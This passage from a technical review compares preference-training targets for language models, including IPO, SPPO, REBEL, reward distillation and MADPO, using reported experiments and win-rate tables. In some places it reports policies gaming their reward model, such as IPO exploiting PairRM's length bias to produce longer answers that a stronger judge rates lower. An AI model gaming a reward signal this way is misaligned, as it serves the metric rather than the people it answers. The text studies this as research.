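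Reinforcement learning research has studied this averaging for q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from an action. *Leverage the Average* (2020) shows that KL regularization implicitly averages successive q-value estimates, so their errors are averaged instead of accumulating. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, this ensures convergence when the errors are independent and centred. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) adds that errors are typically largest early in training, so weighting all rounds equally gives those early errors too much influence. The error in round t is divided by that round's KL coefficient, β, when it enters the policy, so the method uses a larger β when errors are large.

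It is hard to guarantee that successive errors are independent. *StaQ* (2025) points out that algorithms often reuse the previous network and overlapping data, which correlates the errors. In the simple environments it tested, the averaged error still fell below the latest error as training went on, so the errors partly cancelled.

Preference training often satisfies the condition even less well. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts in every round but kept the same preference model, PairRM. New prompts bring new errors on individual responses, but a general bias, such as favouring longer responses, persists in every round. In their iterative IPO runs, average response length rose from 1,693 characters after the first round to 2,760 after the third, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% to 20.1%. Yet PairRM rated the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, which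 Wu and colleagues attribute to IPO exploiting PairRM's length bias.

Gao and colleagues also used the same reward model for three rounds of REBEL with best-of-five selection. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 went from 48.3% to 50.0% and then 49.7%, while the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, fell from 34.5 to 30.0. They suspect overfitting to the training dataset. Repeated reward-model errors would produce a similar pattern, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. Retraining the reward model between rounds on new comparisons would replace its random errors with new ones, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the raters share.

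## What experiments that change the target have found

To measure the effect of the target alone, an experiment has to use the same form of loss, response pairs and starting model for every target. It also has to tune β separately for each one, because binary labels, win rates and reward scores have different scales. Most of the comparisons below change something besides the target.

| Comparison | Policy model | Targets | What else changed |
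|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation against IPO | PaLM 2-XS (2023) | Reward-score difference; binary label | Distillation trains a second model on the same pairs |
| cIPO against IPO | PaLM 2-XS (2023) | AI rater's probability; the same probability rounded to a verdict | Nothing, but both used one β |
| SPPO against IPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023) | Estimated win rate; binary label | SPPO fits each response separately |
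| REBEL against iterative DPO | Pythia, 1.4B and 2.8B (2023) | Reward-score difference; binary label from the same scores | Squared loss against logistic loss |
| REBEL against DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | As above | As above |
| S-SPPO against SPPO | Llama-3-8B (2024) | Win rate moved towards a tie for similar responses; unadjusted win rate | S-SPPO adds a loss term |
| MADPO against IPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) | Rescaled reward difference; binary label | Logistic loss against squared loss |

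All the policy models date from 2023 or 2024, even in papers from 2025 and 2026, and the open-weight ones have at most 8 billion parameters.

### Reward scores and length-skewed pairs

Fisch and colleagues come closest to changing only the target when they compare IPO with distillation from a single reward model, since both methods fit the log-ratio gap by least squares. The researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries in the TL;DR dataset. They used the oracle both to relabel every pair and to score the trained policies, so the labels and the evaluation followed the same standard.

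In the relabelled data, the longer summary won in 61% of pairs ("longer" means at least 10% more tokens). Fisch and colleagues drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each from these data. The longer summary won in 20% of pairs in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. For distillation, they trained a reward model on each set and used its score differences as targets for the same pairs, so distillation had no more labels to learn from than IPO had. They chose each method's coefficient on validation data, and the best value varied with how often the longer summary won. A difference in scale between the two methods' targets therefore can't alone explain the results.

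Distillation earned a higher oracle score than both IPO and DPO when the longer summary won in at most half the training pairs (p < 0.01). It also beat both when the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs. Fisch and colleagues claim no significant advantage at exactly 60%, which is almost the same as the rate in the full data. Score targets may therefore help mainly when the training pairs are unrepresentative.

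The bias in this experiment comes from the choice of pairs, not from flipped labels. The longer summary wins 61% of the pairs in the full data. If the choice was otherwise random, reducing that share to 20% means keeping about six times as large a fraction of the pairs that the shorter summary won as of those that the longer one won. When a reward model can't tell from the content which summary is better, this selection lowers its log-odds for the longer one by 1.83. In the set where the longer summary wins 80% of the time, the log-odds rise by only 0.94. The sets that favour short summaries are thus further from the full data, which helps explain why Fisch and colleagues found them harder.

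The selection would not affect a reward model that could reproduce the oracle's verdict on every pair, because a response that is certain to win its pair remains certain to win however often the pair appears. Random flips do change the verdicts, so the results don't conflict with the earlier prediction that flips distort the reward tilt more than they distort IPO's distribution. The flip experiments described earlier mostly compare losses and corrections for binary labels, so they don't test score targets either.

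The reason a reward model trained on the same pairs should help is less clear. Policy training ran for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, a little over five passes through the data. Over several passes, IPO may start to give near-ties the same margin as clear wins, while a reward model can give them smaller targets. Fisch and colleagues also cite earlier findings that separately trained reward models generalize better than the implicit one in a DPO policy. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

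The setup may also have favoured distillation. All the reward models, apparently including the oracle, started from PaLM 2-XS, and a reward model may imitate a similar model more easily than it imitates people. The error bars cover variation between test examples but not between training runs. Fisch and colleagues found little effect of the random seed in pilot studies, but they did not check this for every method because of the cost.

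### What the reward ensemble adds

When short summaries won at least half the time in the training set, an ensemble of five reward models generally did better than any method with a single reward model. Fisch and colleagues resampled each training set to give the members different length biases, so one member was always trained on data close to the original 61%, however skewed the full set was.

This correction requires knowing that length is the problem. Resampling also uses fewer pairs. If the longer summary won in only 20% of 30,000 pairs, it won 6,000 times, so a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 different pairs. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model's training run brought no gain.

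During training, the policy most often matched the reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the policy's own data. Fisch and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helps by letting the policy learn from models that don't share the bias. Small score gaps may also explain part of the match. When the better summary is the shorter one, a reward model that favours length gives the two summaries similar scores, because the effects of quality and length partly cancel. A policy that has barely moved from the reference also has a small gap between the summaries' implicit rewards, so this model fits it best. The ensemble may therefore work partly by selecting targets with small gaps.

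Pessimistic DPO, which uses no reward model, had no advantage over the distillation methods. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself matters, not only the additional regularization.

### Results without an artificial bias

Fisch and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's Helpfulness data without adding any bias. Single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their head-to-head comparisons, as judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the rest were ties. The ensemble won 49.7% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Against the model before preference training, single-model distillation won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%.

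These comparisons leave out IPO, so they don't isolate the effect of the target, but they give no reason to expect a large gain from reward scores on ordinary preference data. "Unbiased" here means only that nobody skewed the pairs on purpose, so human raters may still have favoured longer answers.

cIPO and IPO are the other pair of methods that both use a squared loss and differ only in their targets. cIPO, which uses soft labels, beat IPO on only two of six datasets, whereas graded targets brought gains in the length experiment. The two results are compatible because Furuta and colleagues gave both methods the same β, which penalizes the method with smaller targets, while Fisch and colleagues removed that penalty by tuning the coefficient for each method. Fisch and colleagues also sampled summaries instead of always taking the most probable next token.

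### Estimated win rates in self-play

SPPO has a much larger lead over IPO, but the two methods differ in more than the target. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the runs that Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The first number in each cell is corrected for response length, and the number in brackets is not. K is the number of responses used to estimate a win rate.

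| Round | IPO | SPPO, K = 2 | SPPO, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.78% (20.77%) | 23.85% (23.53%) | 24.79% (23.51%) |
| 2 | 21.08% (23.38%) | 26.91% (27.24%) | 26.89% (27.62%) |
| 3 | 20.06% (22.47%) | 28.26% (28.22%) | 28.53% (31.02%) |

After three rounds, SPPO leads by 8.5 points on the length-controlled measure. Its lead over IPO's best round is smaller and uncertain, because the paper's text gives IPO's best score as 25.45%, but the highest value in its results table is 23.78%, from the first round. SPPO's lead is 3.1 points if the text is right and 4.8 if the table is.

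The first round is the fairest test because both methods train on responses from the same starting model. SPPO leads by only one point in that round. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points if each prompt counts as a win or a loss. From the second round on, each policy generates its own training responses, and small differences can compound, as with the growing length of IPO's answers.

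IPO's third-round model beat SPPO's according to PairRM, so its weakness on AlpacaEval came from PairRM's preferences no longer matching those of the stronger judge used there. The choice of hyperparameters may have encouraged this mismatch. Wu and colleagues selected the settings for both methods by their win rate according to PairRM, which also supplied the training signal.

SPPO also outperformed IPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The starting model scored 41.93%. After one round, IPO and SPPO were nearly equal at 43.75% and 43.82%, but after three rounds IPO had fallen to 37.45% and SPPO was at 42.68%. A judge's bias towards long answers can't explain this gap, because GSM8K answers are checked for correctness. Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that SPPO outperforms IPO on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, but they report no IPO scores for either benchmark. They report no IPO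 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct either, which scored 38.77% on AlpacaEval with length control after SPPO training.

### What the test with two responses reveals

Wu and colleagues intended the K = 2 runs to test the effect of noise in the estimated win rate, but changing K also changes the size of the target. Because each response's win rate includes a tie with itself, a winner that is certain to beat every rival has a target of 0.25 with K = 2 and 0.4 with K = 5. In other cases the target can be larger with K = 2, because the only opponent is then the weakest of the five responses. If the winner beats the weakest response with probability 0.95 and the other three with probability 0.7, the target is 0.225 with K = 2 and 0.21 with K = 5. The runs therefore vary the noise, the opponents and the strength of the update together. The final scores differ by 0.27 points with length control and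 by 2.8 points without it, and the answers at K = 2 are shorter.

The K = 2 runs are more useful as a comparison with IPO, because SPPO then trains on the same number of responses as IPO and calculates its targets without any information about the other three. It still finishes 8.2 points ahead. Comparing each response with several others therefore seems to explain very little of SPPO's lead, although Wu and colleagues claim it as one of the method's advantages.

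SPPO still differs from IPO in two ways, because it uses PairRM's probability instead of a binary label and fits the two responses separately. When that probability is close to 0 or 1, as *S-SPPO* finds it often is, it is nearly a binary label. SPPO's targets at K = 2 are then close to ±1/4, and its loss is half of IPO's loss (with a target of 1/2) plus a penalty that discourages both responses from losing probability together. So for many pairs, that penalty may be the main difference between the methods. Adding it to IPO and keeping binary labels would test this directly. Until someone runs that test, SPPO's results are better evidence for fitting each response separately than for using estimated win rates.

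Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 responses at test time raised the final SPPO model's length-controlled score from 28.53% to 32.13%, which suggests that training had not captured all the useful signal in PairRM. If the policy had learned mainly to exploit PairRM's errors, the responses PairRM ranked highest would probably not have scored so much better with another judge.

### Scores and verdicts from the same reward model

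In the REBEL paper, Gao and colleagues compared reward scores with binary labels derived from those scores. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR summarization with REBEL, which fitted the difference between two responses' scores, and with iterative DPO, which used only which response scored higher. Both methods sampled new responses from the current policy and scored them with a reward model the same size as the policy. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts.

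| Model and method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4B, PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 1.4B, REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8B, iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B, PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| 2.8B, REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points over iterative DPO is unlikely to be chance, since the values are averages over three seeds and the win rates vary by less than 1.5 points between seeds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because iterative DPO uses a logistic loss that pushes each gap towards infinity. REBEL's policies also moved slightly further from the starting model.

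PPO also trains on the scores, but its loss differs from those of REBEL and DPO. It beat iterative DPO by more than 4 points at both sizes, and its policies stayed slightly closer to the starting model. Two quite different methods thus did better with scores than DPO did with binary labels, so the size of the reward difference probably carries useful information in this setting, although neither comparison changes only the target.

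The reward model's scores are a poor measure of these gains. Ordinary DPO, which Gao and colleagues trained on the original preference dataset, scored 2.40 at the larger size, higher than iterative DPO. But its win rate was 53.7%, almost 10 points lower, and its KL divergence from the starting policy was 64.3, more than twice as high. When a policy has moved that far, a high score may reflect the reward model's errors more than better summaries.

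REBEL's advantage over DPO was smaller when Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five responses. The first round of REBEL used the same pairs as DPO and scored 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control, compared with 44.9% for DPO. Without length control, the scores were 41.8% and 41.6%. REBEL scored 34.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.0 for DPO, and 75.8% on GSM8K, compared with 74.6%.

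Gao and colleagues attribute these differences to the more detailed information in reward gaps. That explanation is plausible, but most of the differences are small, and the squared loss may account for some of them. Selecting the best and worst of five responses also leaves mostly large reward gaps, so a binary label loses less information than it would for closely matched responses. Running IPO on the same pairs with a tuned β would show how much the scores themselves contribute.

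### Targets adjusted for similarity or difficulty

Two newer methods still use the information from a preference or reward model but change how closely the policy has to follow it. One of them, S-SPPO, moves an estimated win rate towards one half when the two responses have similar meanings. With Llama-3-8B, *S-SPPO* reports a win rate of 52.19% on AlpacaEval 2.0, or 47.46% after length control. Wu and colleagues' own SPPO model, trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached 39.85%, or 38.77% after length control.

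The difference between these scores doesn't measure the effect of the adjusted target, because they come from separate papers and S-SPPO also adds its loss term on the model's internal representations. According to *S-SPPO*, standard SPPO self-play gets worse over time, whereas in Wu and colleagues' runs the AlpacaEval score rose in every round for both starting models. SPPO's performance may therefore depend on details of the setup. Isolating the target's effect would require running S-SPPO without the additional term and comparing it with SPPO under the same settings.

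MADPO, from Rho, changes the target by reweighting each record in the DPO loss. Suppose the reward model scores y higher than y′ by Δ, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry with these rewards. For pairs with close rewards, Rho multiplies the loss by σ(cΔ)/σ(Δ) when y won and by σ(−cΔ)/σ(−Δ) when it lost, with c above 1. Since y wins in a fraction σ(Δ) of the records, the weighted shares of wins and losses are σ(cΔ) and σ(−cΔ). The best fit is therefore β·h = cΔ. With c = 2, a reward difference of 1 becomes a target of 2.

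For clear preferences, c is below 1, which should reduce the target in the same way. But Rho caps the weight at 1 for any record that strongly contradicts the reward model, to keep a wrong label from destabilizing training. With unlimited verdicts, this cap removes most of the reduction. At Δ = 4 and c = 0.5, the target is 3.89 with the cap and would be 2 without it. However small c is, the capped weights can lower the target by at most log 2, or 0.69.

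This calculation fits Rho's ablation, in which strengthening the signal from close pairs brought the largest gains. Weakening the signal from clear pairs mattered mainly when the model always chose the most probable next token. The ablation is stronger evidence about the target than MADPO's large win over IPO, because it keeps the logistic loss. MADPO also beat β-DPO, which adapts β to each batch instead of each pair, by about 5 percentage points at ordinary sampling temperatures and 11.3 at a high one. Rho reports that the cap kept training from collapsing in a test with adversarial labels, but this result is more about stability than the quality of the learned preferences.

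Rho's results raise the question of whether reward-score targets work better when they keep the reward model's spacing between responses, as in distillation and REBEL, or when they widen the gaps for close pairs relative to clear ones, as in MADPO. Both approaches beat methods trained on binary labels, but these experiments don't compare them with each other. An experiment could do this without changing the form of the loss by using a squared loss with the target cΔ in one run and Δ in another, with β tuned separately for each.
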